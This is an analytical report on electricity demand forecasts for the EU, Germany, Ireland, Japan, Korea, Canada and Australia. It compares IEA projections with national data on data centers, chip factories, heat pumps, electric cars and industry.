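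The forecast for cooling is less speculative because hot summers are already leading people to buy air conditioners. The summer of 2026 was Europe's warmest on record, according to *How Europe’s electricity markets survived the stress test of the heatwave* (2026), a factsheet from Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation linked to the Greens. Yet an air conditioner that draws 1 kW for 500 hours a year uses only 500 kWh, so ten million new ones would add 5 TWh a year. Cooling strains the grid on hot evenings much more than it raises demand over the year.

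The forecast growth in buildings' electricity demand is about 28 TWh a year. Data centers might account for 8 TWh of that, based on the IEA's older projection. Adding two million heat pumps and ten million air conditioners a year would bring the total to 21 TWh, before subtracting the savings from more efficient lamps and appliances. The rest of the commercial sector would have to add the remaining 7 TWh a year, plus enough to offset those savings. That is possible, but it would be a marked change from 2025, when demand across all sectors grew by about 15 TWh after correcting for weather.

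### Industry

In its forecast for industry, the IEA explicitly assumes a "moderate" recovery in production. An increase of 50 TWh would restore a little over half of the electricity demand industry has lost since 2021, so factories would still use about 4% less electricity in 2030 than before the energy crisis.

There was little sign of a recovery in 2025. The purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of manufacturers, is above 50 when more companies report that business is improving than worsening. The euro area index averaged about 5% higher in January to November than a year earlier, but it rose above 50 only in August, when it reached 50.7 after about three years below 50.

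The industries that use the most electricity did worse than the survey suggests. Steel and aluminum output was stable, and chemical output fell. The chemical industry was running 9.5% below its pre-crisis level of 2014–2019, according to its trade association, Cefic. Carmakers produced about 10% fewer vehicles than in 2019. Pharmaceutical production grew strongly, but drug factories use little electricity relative to the value of their output. The value of industrial output could therefore recover while industrial electricity use barely rises.

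The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. In July, the IEA attributed stronger demand growth in the EU to electrification, a cold first quarter and cooling during heat waves. It mentioned manufacturing or industry as a reason for growth in China and the United States, but not in the EU. New car registrations rose by 5.4% in the first ten months of the year, but trend reports that European manufacturers have gained little from the boom in electric cars. An imported electric car uses as much electricity for charging as one built in Germany, but making it adds no factory demand in the EU.

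Energy costs are less of an obstacle for now than they were in 2022. Wholesale electricity prices rose sharply in the spring of 2026, but Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported in *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026) that the prices businesses pay were still falling. Many companies sign power contracts a year or more in advance, so they may still be paying prices from before the crisis, and some of the increase could reach them later.

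In February 2025, the European Commission also launched the Clean Industrial Deal to mobilize more than €100 billion for clean manufacturing, and a companion plan aims to lower energy costs for heavy industry. If these measures fail and industrial use stays flat, total demand would rise by 245 TWh, or 1.9% a year, instead of 295 TWh.

### Germany

The IEA expects electricity demand in Germany, the EU's largest economy, to grow by an average of more than 2.5% a year from 2026 to 2030, up from around 0.5% in 2025. Germany uses roughly 500 TWh a year, so yearly growth would have to rise from about 2.5 TWh to 13 TWh. Over five years, demand would increase by some 65 TWh, more than a fifth of the EU's total increase.

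The IEA gives the same reasons as for the EU: more electric vehicles and heat pumps, and a gradual recovery in energy-intensive industry, which it again describes as an assumption. Germany is especially exposed if the recovery doesn't happen, because it produces a lot of chemicals and cars.

Electric cars alone cannot account for the difference. Germans registered about 545,000 battery-electric cars in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. If the 60.7% rise in the first ten months of 2026 holds for the whole year, they will register about 875,000. At 3,000 kWh each, those cars would add 2.6 TWh a year, or 0.5% of German demand. This would double the growth rate of 2025, but heating, industry and other uses would still have to account for four-fifths of the forecast increase.

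Grid costs could slow electrification. Germany's latest plan raised its estimate of the investment needed in transmission lines by 2045 from €320 billion to €440 billion. Customers pay for most grid investment through their electricity bills, and higher bills make heat pumps and electric furnaces less attractive. The coalition government that took office in 2025 has promised to lower energy costs. Its review of the energy transition also argued for giving more weight to total system costs, and projected that Germany would meet its 2030 offshore wind target two years late.

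### Demand after the gas shock

The Strait of Hormuz crisis began after the IEA made its forecast. It pushed European gas prices to their highest level since 2022–2023, and average wholesale electricity prices in the EU were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The gas shock of 2022 led to two years of falling electricity demand, but in July 2026 the IEA forecast that EU demand would grow by 2% in 2026, up from the 1.5% it had expected a year earlier.

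Growth of 2% is about 50 TWh, more than twice the increase in 2025 and not far below the average the forecast requires. One reason for the difference from 2022 is that electricity prices depend less on gas. In Europe's wholesale markets, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all the others, and that plant often burns gas. Renewables supplied 48% of the EU's electricity in 2025, and as solar and wind output grows, gas plants set the price in fewer hours. By summer 2026, solar covered more than half of midday demand, according to Heinrich Böll Stiftung. New gas export terminals, mainly in North America, also eased the shortage.

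The shock affected electricity demand in both directions. Expensive fuel encouraged people to buy electric cars, while expensive gas and power made it harder for factories to recover. EU buyers are on course to register about 900,000 more battery-electric cars in 2026 than in 2025, which will add 2.7 TWh a year, but a fall of just 1% in industrial electricity use would remove 8 TWh. If the shock causes more plant closures, it will reduce electricity demand in the next few years, even if it speeds up electrification in the long run.

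Weather again accounts for part of the growth. The IEA cites the cold first quarter, and heat waves followed. In Central and Eastern Europe, wholesale prices neared €1,000 per megawatt-hour in some hours as demand soared, drought cut hydropower and nuclear plants ran short of cooling water. If the weather added as much to growth in 2026 as it did in 2025, underlying growth would be about 1.7%, still a clear acceleration. However, the 2% figure is a mid-year forecast, and the heat waves and the effects on industry could change the final number.

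### The forecasting record and another view

In the February 2025 edition of its annual report, the IEA expected EU electricity demand to return to its 2021 level no earlier than 2027. A year later, it pushed that date back to no earlier than 2028. The first forecast was not strictly wrong, because it gave only the earliest date, but the expected recovery was still at least two years away.

Weak growth in 2025 explains some of the delay. In July 2025, halfway through the year, the IEA forecast that demand would grow 1.1%. It grew 0.9%, even though a cold winter had raised demand. The difference is only about 5 TWh, but the forecast was too optimistic, as it was about the delay. The agency's July 2025 forecast for 2026, however, now looks too low.

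Separate scenarios for Europe show the same causes of growth. *Europe foresees 20% rise in power demand driven by electrification* (2026), a news article from June, describes draft scenarios in which transport, heating, industry and hydrogen production raise demand by 20%. At the IEA's rate of 2.3% a year, that would take about eight years. Over ten years, the same rise would average 1.8% a year, and over fifteen years 1.2%. The scenarios are not forecasts, and hydrogen production in particular depends on plants that companies have yet to build.

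EU demand seems most likely to grow somewhat more slowly than the 2.3% a year the IEA expects. If transport adds 70 TWh by 2030 instead of 100 TWh, industry adds nothing and everything else goes as the IEA expects, demand would rise by 215 TWh, or 1.7% a year. It would still pass its 2021 level in 2028, since that requires only about 110 TWh of growth. The heavier reliance on transport and industry affects how far demand rises after that year.

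## Ireland, where data center use is metered

Ireland uses little more than 1% of the European Union's electricity, but its data center figures come from meters, while analysts rely on bottom-up estimates for the United States. Data centers used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, and accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in national consumption over that period.

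### What the statistics office counts

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) published its latest annual figures on data center electricity use in July 2026. It gets readings for every meter on the mains network from ESB Networks, which runs the local grid. The readings don't show which meters belong to data centers, so CSO staff searched about 2.6 million meters for them, according to the background notes to *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*. They checked what business the largest users were in, looked for the names of known operators among meters above half a gigawatt-hour (GWh) a year, and examined every meter above 1 GWh. A gigawatt-hour is a thousandth of a TWh, and a site that uses 1 GWh a year draws only 114 kW on average, so the search should catch any data center of significant size.

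The CSO still has to judge which meters to count, because there is no agreed definition of a data center. It looks for meters with high consumption that don't belong to a large workplace or to another activity, such as cement making. This leaves out server rooms in office buildings, which Berkeley Lab includes in its US estimates. If an Irish company moves its computing from its own office to a data center, the statistics show electricity use rising in data centers and falling among other customers.

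Revisions to Ireland's metered figures have been small. The quarterly figures in the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) add up to 6,969 GWh for 2024, and a year later the agency put the total at 6,973 GWh, a change of less than 0.1%. By comparison, Berkeley Lab's update lowered its estimate of US data center use in 2023 by almost 5%.

### Ten years of growth

| Metered use, GWh | Total | All other customers | Data centers | Data centers' share of total |
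|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24,600 | 23,360 | 1,240 | 5% |
| 2016 | 25,356 | 23,874 | 1,482 | 6% |
| 2017 | 25,725 | 23,963 | 1,762 | 7% |
| 2018 | 26,730 | 24,548 | 2,182 | 8% |
| 2019 | 26,505 | 24,015 | 2,490 | 9% |
| 2020 | 27,056 | 24,025 | 3,030 | 11% |
| 2021 | 28,506 | 24,493 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2022 | 29,824 | 24,551 | 5,273 | 18% |
| 2023 | 30,581 | 24,242 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2024 | 31,903 | 24,930 | 6,973 | 22% |
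| 2025 | 32,986 | 25,324 | 7,663 | 23% |

Data centers used more than six times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2015, while all other customers together used 8% more. Data centers' share of growth depends heavily on the years chosen:

| Increase, GWh | Data centers | All other customers | Total | Data centers' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | 942 | 1,188 | 2,130 | 44% |
| 2018 to 2023 | 4,157 | −306 | 3,851 | 108% |
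| 2023 to 2024 | 634 | 688 | 1,322 | 48% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 690 | 394 | 1,083 | 64% |
| 2015 to 2025 | 6,423 | 1,964 | 8,386 | 77% |

The leap day in 2024 makes little difference. Without it, the shares for the last two years would be 50% and 61%.

Data centers' share of the growth in electricity use exceeds 100% when everyone else's use falls. Between 2018 and 2023, data centers added 4,157 GWh and other customers used 306 GWh less, so the national total rose by less than data centers added. A share close to 100% means that other customers' use was flat overall. In either case, new homes, electric cars and factories may still have added demand that efficiency or high prices offset.

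The formula gives no meaningful share when total demand falls. In 2019, data center use rose by 308 GWh and national use fell by 225 GWh, which gives a share of −137%. When total demand rises only slightly, the share can reach several hundred percent. For short periods, the changes in GWh are more informative than the percentage.

Data centers' share of growth in electricity use fell from 112% in 2022 and 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 2025, for two reasons. Data centers added an average of 662 GWh a year in the later period, down from 1,164 GWh, while other customers' use rose by about 540 GWh a year after falling by about 125 GWh a year. Most of the change came from the recovery in other customers' use, since the share would still have fallen to 68% if data centers had kept adding 1,164 GWh a year.

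### Why the official percentages differ

Irish agencies have published several other figures for the same share. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), gives 85% for 2015 to 2023 in its *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025). The CSO's series gives the same result for those years. The share since 2015 has dropped from 85% to 77% only because two more years of data are available.

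*Energy in Ireland* (2025), from the national energy agency, the Sustainable Energy Authority of Ireland (SEAI), attributes 88.2% of the growth in electricity demand from 2015 to 2024 to data centers, compared with 79% in the CSO's series. The two agencies agree on how much data centers used in 2024, because SEAI's 21.2% of 32.9 TWh is 6.97 TWh, so they must disagree about total demand. The 5.7 TWh increase in data center use is 88% of growth only if national demand rose by 6.5 TWh, but the CSO's meters recorded a rise of 7.3 TWh. SEAI's total includes electricity that users generate for themselves, which may explain some of the difference.

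On-site solar power, which grid meters miss, also affects the CSO's figures. Irish solar output rose by 50% in 2025 to 1.65 TWh, and a third of that output came from sites other than large solar farms, according to SEAI's *National Energy Balance* (2026). If those smaller sites grew at the same rate and their owners used half of their output, unmetered use rose by roughly 90 GWh. Adding this to the total would lower data centers' share of growth in 2025 from 64% to 59%.

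### Electric cars and heat pumps

Ireland does not meter electrification separately. The closest measure is electricity use at stand-alone vehicle charge points, which rose from 33 GWh in 2024 to 47 GWh in 2025, according to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026). This 14 GWh increase is about 1% of the growth in national electricity consumption, but it excludes cars charged through a household's ordinary meter.

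EirGrid, which operates the national transmission grid, and SONI, its Northern Irish counterpart, assume in their *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* that a battery-electric car uses 0.157 kWh per kilometer and that Irish buyers register about 150,000 new cars a year. At 15,000 km a year, each car would use about 2,360 kWh. As a rough upper limit, if every new car were battery-electric, a year's sales would add about 350 GWh to annual demand, half of what data centers added in 2025.

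According to EirGrid and SONI's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035*, heat pumps account for about 2% of Irish electricity demand, or around 0.7 TWh. This figure is modeled from the number of heat pumps and the heat their buildings need. SEAI estimates that the heat drawn from the air and ground by heat pumps rose by 18% in 2025. If their electricity use rose at the same rate, it increased by about 110 GWh, a tenth of national growth and a sixth of the growth from data centers.

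Total household use, which includes most heat pumps, home charging and new homes, rose by only 125 GWh in 2025. Existing homes must therefore have used less electricity for everything else, or solar panels must have covered more of that use. Household use per connection has also fallen since 2016, as the number of connections rose by 11% and total household use by 8%. Electrification is increasing in Ireland, but savings elsewhere offset much of its effect on the totals.

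Many of the new heat pumps don't fit the narrow definition of electrification either. EirGrid's central forecast is for 675,000 heat pumps in Ireland in 2030. Only 240,000 are in older homes, where they usually replace a boiler. Another 426,000 are in homes built with a heat pump, where there was no fuel to replace, so their electricity use counts as other growth.

The same forecast has 768,000 electric vehicles in 2030, below the government target of 927,000. EirGrid used the official targets a year earlier but has since lowered its assumptions. SEAI's *National Energy Projections 2025* (2025) likewise concludes that it is "no longer realistic" to expect Ireland to meet many of its 2030 climate targets in full, and lists slow adoption of electric vehicles and renewable heating among the delays.

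EirGrid nevertheless expects electrification to matter more in the next decade than in the last. In its central forecast, total demand rises by 40% between 2024 and 2035, and heat pumps' share of demand rises from 2% to 7%, so they account for about a fifth of the growth. Data centers and other large technology sites add 911 megavolt-amperes of demand, which is close to 911 megawatts for this kind of equipment. If they drew that much power constantly, they would add 8 TWh a year, somewhat more than half of the growth.

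### The limits on new connections

Most Irish data centers are in and around Dublin, where the grid has little room for more. In November 2021, the energy regulator, the CRU, directed EirGrid and ESB Networks to offer a data center a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. One criterion was whether the applicant could install its own generators or storage to match its full demand. The CRU said it did not consider a moratorium appropriate, but according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. By June 2025, EirGrid had signed a contract with only one new data center under these rules.

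The direction did not apply to existing contracts. Data centers and other large technology sites have contracts for about 2,400 MVA and drew 959 MVA in 2024, so they could more than double their demand without new contracts. Almost all of the unused capacity is in the Dublin region, and EirGrid expects that some of it will never be used.

The CRU replaced the 2021 direction in December 2025. Under the new policy, as summarized in DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), a data center that wants a connection larger than 10 MVA must meet two main requirements:

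- It must provide new dispatchable generation, meaning power plants or storage that can run on demand, on the site or near it. These have to be able to supply as much electricity to the network as the data center takes out.
- It must support new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual demand. It has six years to do so, according to The Irish Times (2026).

The grid companies must also consider whether the local network is already strained. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, and its renewable requirement is about 700 GWh. Meeting that would take about 270 MW of wind turbines if they averaged 30% of their full output.

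ClientEarth, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Friends of the Irish Environment are challenging the policy in court. They argue that it breaches Ireland's climate law because data centers can rely heavily on fossil fuels, as reported in The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026). The High Court began hearing the case in November 2026. The regulator denies any breach and mainly argues that its primary role is to protect the security of the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

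### Whether the limits show in the data

Growth in Irish data centers' electricity use slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in both 2024 and 2025. A restriction that began in late 2021 appears to have caused the slowdown. Its effect would be gradual, since a new data center takes several years to build and fill. In 2025, data centers' use grew by around 17% worldwide and, by Berkeley Lab's estimate, by 22% in the United States, which also suggests that the restriction slowed growth in Ireland.

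However, the companies with contracts had plenty of unused capacity, so the limits can't have directly stopped most of them from growing. The limits would have affected companies whose existing sites were full or who had no contract in Dublin. Some of the difference may also reflect where AI data centers are being built. In the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*, an energy expert at University College Cork says companies are now choosing countries with "lots of spare capacity" on their grids. Ireland's lack of spare capacity would put them off even without a formal limit.

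The limits probably explain part of the slowdown, but the single new contract is the clearest evidence of their effect, more so than the meter readings. The 2025 policy cannot have affected these readings, and growth over the next few years will still come mainly from the older contracts.

The new policy may also make the series less complete, because the CSO's figures exclude electricity a data center gets directly from its own gas plant.

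### Applying the Irish figures elsewhere

Data centers' 77% share of electricity demand growth in Ireland is a poor guide to larger economies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all have data centers there that serve users in many other countries, so the electricity these centers use depends on where a few multinational companies choose to build and only loosely on the Irish economy. A single new data center drawing a steady 100 MW would add demand equal to 81% of Ireland's total growth in 2025, compared with 1% of growth in the United States. If data centers accounted for 77% of the growth the IEA expects in the European Union by 2030, they would add about 227 TWh, five times what the agency projects they will add in all of Europe.

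Ireland's metered data are useful for testing shortcuts that analysts take elsewhere, such as treating all large electricity users as data centers. Irish large energy users, a category that includes factories, used 915 GWh more in 2025, or 84% of national growth. Data centers alone accounted for 64%.

EirGrid had forecast that data centers would use 9.4 TWh in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). The CSO metered 7.7 TWh. Compared directly, the forecast looks 23% too high, but much of the gap may be a difference in definition, because EirGrid's category includes other large technology sites and leaves out smaller data centers.

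Another shortcut is to assume that other businesses' electricity use is flat and attribute all growth in business consumption to data centers. This would have worked well in Ireland for years, because other businesses used only 1% more electricity in 2023 than in 2016. Then their use rose by 2.0% in 2024 and 1.7% in 2025. For 2025, the shortcut would have put growth in data center consumption at 959 GWh, but the meters recorded 690 GWh. The comparison between US commercial sales and Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2025 depends on the same assumption.

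## Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia

Advanced economies outside the United States and the European Union use about 3,500 TWh of electricity a year, roughly two-thirds of it in Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia. The IEA expects demand in these four countries to grow at almost the same rate through 2030, though growth in 2025 ranged from zero to more than 3%.

| | Growth in 2025 | Forecast yearly growth, 2026–2030 | Causes of future growth named by the IEA |
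|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | around 1.6% | 1.2% | Data centers, chip factories, electrification |
| Korea | about zero | 1.3% | Chip factories, AI data centers, electrification |
| Canada | just over 3% | 1.3% | Data centers, electrification of heating and transport |
| Australia | just over 1% | 1.2% | None |

The 2025 figures use data through November for Japan and Korea and through October for Canada. The demand table in *Electricity 2026* has no rows for these countries, so the TWh amounts below come from national sources or are round figures.

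### Japan

The increase in 2025 reversed a decline that had lasted about a decade. Japanese planners had expected demand to keep falling as the population shrank, but they changed their forecasts because of data centers and chip factories, according to Zawya's *Japan could face potential power supply crunch in 2050, grid monitor says*. The article reports scenarios from the Organization for Cross-regional Coordination of Transmission Operators (OCCTO), which coordinates Japan's regional grids. In the highest scenario, demand reaches about 1,250 TWh in 2050 (the article misprints this as 1.25 TWh), 42% above its 2019 level. This implies that demand in 2019 was roughly 880 TWh.

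If demand is still near 880 TWh, it rose by about 14 TWh in 2025. The IEA attributes the rise to temperatures, data centers and electrification but doesn't say how much each contributed. Data centers probably added about 3 TWh, assuming their consumption grew at the worldwide rate of 17% from about 19 TWh in 2024.

The IEA's forecast of around 1% growth in 2026 allows a rough estimate of the weather's effect in 2025. If underlying growth in 2025 was also around 1%, weather accounted for a little over a third of that year's increase, or about half after allowing for the extra day in 2024. This is only a guess, because underlying growth may have been faster or slower.

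The IEA expects household electricity use to fall by 0.6% a year from 2026 to 2030 as appliances and homes become more efficient, while commercial and industrial use rises by 1.8% a year. If households use about a quarter of the electricity, total demand would grow by 1.2% a year.

| Japan, TWh (approximate) | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 220 | 213 | −7 |
| Businesses and industry | 660 | 722 | +62 |
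| Total | 880 | 935 | +55 |

Japan's population is shrinking by about half a percent a year, so consumption per person would rise by around 1.7% a year.

In April 2025 the IEA projected that Japan's data centers would use around 15 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, and that this would account for more than half of the country's demand growth. That would require total demand to grow by less than 30 TWh over those six years, or under 0.6% a year. Such slow growth was a normal expectation at the time, and OCCTO had forecast 0.6% a year in January 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025).

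The IEA's newer forecast is about twice as high. Adding the increase in 2025 gives total growth of about 68 TWh from 2024 to 2030. The 15 TWh from data centers is only 22% of that, and they would have to add 34 TWh to account for half. The IEA may have raised its projection for Japan since April 2025, but its projection for the world in 2030 has barely changed.

OCCTO's figures suggest a somewhat higher share. It expects additional demand from new and expanded data centers to rise from 0.64 GW in fiscal 2026 to 6.61 GW in fiscal 2035, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 27* (2026). A steady increase would bring this demand to about 3.3 GW in fiscal 2030, which is at most 29 TWh a year, or 43% of the growth. But delays and revised plans have pushed much of the increase toward the end of the period, according to Shulman Advisory's *Data Center Market Update 2* (2026).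 The IEA's projected 15 TWh is equivalent to a steady 1.7 GW, which is plausible for 2030 if growth starts slowly.

Data centers would then account for between a fifth and two-fifths of Japan's growth, probably nearer a fifth. The IEA forecasts that demand from businesses and industry will grow by about 62 TWh in five years, of which data centers account for perhaps 13 TWh and new chip factories less than 9 TWh. The remaining 40 TWh or so would have to come from electrification and other growth, and the IEA doesn't say how much it expects from either.

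In its January 2025 forecast, OCCTO expected demand in Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island, to grow by 1.2% a year, twice the national rate. Data center companies and the state-backed chipmaker Rapidus are building there. A Tokyo Gas subsidiary and its partners also plan a data center at a former paper mill in Kushiro, also in Hokkaido, according to Shulman Advisory (2026). Paper mills use a lot of electricity, so a data center on such a site may partly replace demand that Japan has already lost.

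How much of this growth arrives by 2030 could depend on grid connections. Eight large utilities are building or expanding substations at 30 sites to add about 15 GW of capacity by the early 2030s. In October 2026 the economy ministry began discussing faster connections for data centers and chip factories, because requests had risen sharply in some regions.

### Korea

Korea's electricity use hardly changed in 2025 even though the country had its hottest July on record. The average peak that month was 5.6% higher than a year earlier, and in August demand reached a record 104 GW.

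The heat probably added little to the year's total. If all electricity use in July rose by 5.6%, and July accounts for about 9% of a normal year, that increase added 0.5% to annual demand. The lack of a leap day reduced it by about 0.3%. Without either effect, demand would probably have fallen by about 0.2%, and by more if the August heat also added to the total.

The IEA does not explain why Korea's electricity demand was flat. Weak manufacturing is a likely reason, because industry uses about half of the country's electricity and the agency reports that industry slowed in many countries in 2025 amid uncertainty over trade.

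Growth of 1.3% a year would be a clear change for Korea. The country uses a little under 600 TWh a year, so demand would rise by nearly 40 TWh by 2030. That is 7 to 8 TWh a year, equivalent to adding a steady load of about 0.9 GW every year. The IEA lists the causes as clusters of chip factories, AI data centers and electrification, but does not say how much each contributes, so the order may not reflect their size.

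Korea's government is preparing for higher demand. Its 15-year electricity plan, finalized in 2025, includes two large nuclear reactors of about 1.4 GW each and a small one of 0.7 GW. The need is somewhat urgent, because the country had a reserve of only 9.4%, or about 10 GW, when demand reached a record in August. Chip factories and data centers run day and night, so each new one adds to peak demand as well as to the yearly total.

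Korea's forecast is harder to assess than Japan's because its electricity demand has not yet started to rise. Korea is well placed to benefit from the AI boom, but in 2025 any new demand from chips and data centers was too small to offset declines elsewhere in the economy.

### Chip factories as an indirect effect of AI

AI raises electricity demand both where companies run chips and where manufacturers make them, but data center statistics cover only the electricity used to run them. The IEA counts servers, storage, network equipment, cooling, backup power, and small on-site uses such as lighting and office equipment. Electricity used before a server reaches the site, including to make its chips, counts as industrial demand.

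A chip factory uses a lot of electricity to keep its air almost free of dust and at a constant temperature and humidity. It also powers vacuum pumps, chillers, water purification systems and the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Most of this equipment runs around the clock because stopping it can ruin weeks of work.

Making AI hardware and running it often use electricity in different countries. Samsung and SK Hynix, both Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The electricity used by a server in Texas with this memory is counted as American data center demand, while the electricity used to make the memory is counted as Korean industrial demand. AI could therefore add substantially to Korea's electricity demand even if the country has few data centers.

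Some of this demand falls outside advanced economies. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI processors, but it isn't an OECD member, so the IEA classes it as an emerging economy.

Suppose a new Korean factory draws a steady 500 MW, or 4.4 TWh a year, and 40% of its output goes into AI servers. AI then accounts for about 1.8 TWh of new industrial demand. If the country's data centers add 3 TWh over the same period, counting only data centers leaves out more than a third of the 4.8 TWh of growth connected with AI and data centers. But the 3 TWh also includes ordinary computing, so data centers' share of growth can be higher or lower than AI's share.

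Chip factories' electricity use depends on how many chips they make each year, so it would level off if production stopped growing. Data centers' use would continue to rise, because the number of chips running would keep growing until companies retired as many servers as they installed.

OCCTO, Japan's grid coordinator, expects data centers and chip factories to add around 7.6 GW to peak demand by fiscal 2035. Data centers account for 6.6 GW of that, leaving roughly 1 GW for chip factories, or at most 9 TWh a year. Even if every chip went into an AI server, the indirect effect on Japan's demand from making chips would be about a seventh of the direct effect from data centers.

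The ratio is probably higher in Korea, where chipmaking is a much larger part of the economy. Electricity demand from chipmaking counts as other growth, as does demand from the new American chip plants.

### Canada

Of the four countries, Canada had the fastest growth in electricity demand in 2025, and the full-year figure is higher than the IEA's early estimate. Electricity available for consumption rose by 3.6% to 618.3 TWh, according to Statistics Canada's *Electricity generation from combustibles and renewables sharply increase amid another dry year* (2026). This measure is generation plus imports minus exports, so it also includes power line losses.

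| Canada, TWh | Generation | Imports | Exports | Available for consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 646.1 | 9.3 | 73.1 | 582.3 |
| 2022 | 630.7 | 14.1 | 65.4 | 579.4 |
| 2023 | 624.8 | 21.7 | 49.5 | 597.0 |
| 2024 | 609.2 | 23.3 | 35.8 | 596.7 |
| 2025 | 625.2 | 25.2 | 32.1 | 618.3 |

Available electricity rose by almost 22 TWh in 2025, more than in the previous eight years combined. It had also risen by nearly 18 TWh in 2023, then stayed level in 2024. Two jumps in three years don't show a steady trend, and the next year could easily be flat again.

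The cold winter explains part of the increase. Canada had almost 10% more heating degree days than in 2024, and many homes, especially in Quebec, have electric heating. Neither Statistics Canada nor the IEA estimates the effect on demand. If space heating uses between 10% and 15% of Canada's electricity, or 60 to 90 TWh, 10% more heating would have added 6 to 9 TWh, between a quarter and two-fifths of the increase.

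The weather can't explain the whole rise, because heating would then have to use over 200 TWh, more than a third of the country's electricity. Something else must have added at least 12 TWh, but neither agency identifies it.

The IEA's forecast of 1.3% a year implies an increase of about 41 TWh by 2030, or 8 TWh a year. The annual increase is close to the possible effect of the cold winter, so one mild year could cancel a year's growth.

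Data centers may account for about a third of the growth in Canada's electricity demand. In the baseline scenario of the Canada Energy Regulator's *Canada Energy Futures 2026* (2026), they add 1.5 GW of load by 2030, mostly in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec. The regulator chose this figure after reviewing the plans of utilities and grid operators, because its models can't yet reliably estimate long-term data center demand.

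| Added data center load by 2030 | Electricity use at full load, TWh a year | Share of the IEA's 41 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scenario: 0.5 GW | 4 | 11% |
| Baseline: 1.5 GW | 13 | 32% |
| Higher scenario: 2.7 GW | 24 | 58% |

These shares are upper limits for each scenario, since data centers seldom run at full load. The regulator doesn't treat its scenarios as forecasts or assign them probabilities, but their range shows that data centers could be anything from a minor cause to the main cause of the same total growth.

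The regulator's results for total demand agree with the IEA's. In the baseline, electricity demand rises by 44% between 2023 and 2050, or about 1.4% a year. The growth comes from many uses, including electric cars, and in every scenario electricity demand grows faster than total energy demand.

The electric car assumption is out of date. All the regulator's scenarios include a federal standard that required 60% of new vehicles to be zero-emission by 2030 and 100% by 2035. In February 2026, after the modeling was complete, the government announced that it would repeal the standard. It now has an aspirational goal of 90% by 2040.

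The effect by 2030 is moderate. Canadians buy around 1.8 million new vehicles a year. If the electric share is 20 percentage points lower from 2027 to 2030 than it would have been, there will be about 1.4 million fewer electric vehicles on the road. At 3,600 kWh each, those vehicles would have used 5 TWh a year, an eighth of the growth the IEA expects. The baseline already reflects the end of the consumer carbon price in April 2025, which also set back electrification by making gas heating cheaper.

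### Australia

Australia's forecast is the hardest to reconcile with national figures. The IEA expects demand to grow by 1.2% a year, hardly faster than in 2025, while the national grid operator expects much faster growth, mainly from electrification and data centers. In its pages on Australia, the IEA discusses power plants and batteries but does not explain the growth in demand.

The Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO's) *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) covers the National Electricity Market, the grid that serves the eastern and southern states but not Western Australia or the Northern Territory. In its central scenario, electricity use rises from 204 TWh in 2025–26 to 308 TWh in 2035–36 (years run from July to June), an average of 4.2% a year.

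The two forecasts conflict even before 2030, though they cover different periods and AEMO expects some kinds of growth, including the electrification of industry, to speed up after that year. Over the four years to 2029–30, AEMO expects data centers' use to triple from 5 TWh to around 15 TWh. At the IEA's 1.2% a year, total use on this grid would also rise by 10 TWh over the same period. Both forecasts could hold only if use by everyone else stayed flat.

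AEMO forecasts data center demand by averaging the results of two methods. The first starts with a list of proposed projects and gives each a probability of completion, based on how similar projects progressed between 2025 and 2026. The second starts with the economy's expected demand for computing.

The probabilities matter because the list is long and unreliable. It has 225 projects with 67 GW of connection capacity, up from 38 GW a year earlier. Developers have since canceled about 36% of the projects on the 2025 list. They even canceled more than 30% of the projects that grid companies had classed as committed, which usually means the developer has a connection agreement.

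Connection capacity is also a poor measure of electricity use. Existing data centers have 2.2 GW of capacity but use only 27% of it on average. That share should rise, since operators often take five to ten years to fill a new site. But AEMO expects even mature sites to average only 45–51%, because operators plan for spare capacity and sites differ in their computing work. The same pattern may explain why Japanese utilities are adding 15 GW of substation capacity for less than 7 GW of data center demand.

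This makes part of the forecast fairly safe. If existing Australian sites reached 45–51% of their capacity, they would use 9 to 10 TWh a year, 4 to 5 TWh more than now. That is almost half of the increase AEMO expects by 2029–30, though some sites will take longer to fill.

Recent growth also supports the forecast. Average data center demand rose from nearly 200 MW in January 2018 to more than 700 MW in June 2026, according to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026). Data centers used about 3.9 TWh in 2024–25, according to an analysis for AEMO reported by Danne, Groom and colleagues (2026) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. Their use rose 28% to 5 TWh a year later, and would have to grow about 32% a year to reach 15 TWh by 2029–30.

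The forecast in that earlier analysis was only 12 TWh for 2029–30. Oxford Economics' *Data centres energy demand outlook in Australia* reports that the 2026 forecast, which the firm helped prepare, is 31% higher for that year. The IEA made its forecast before this revision. But even 12 TWh would leave little room for other growth if total demand rose by only the IEA's 1.2% a year, so the IEA's figure for Australia looks too low.

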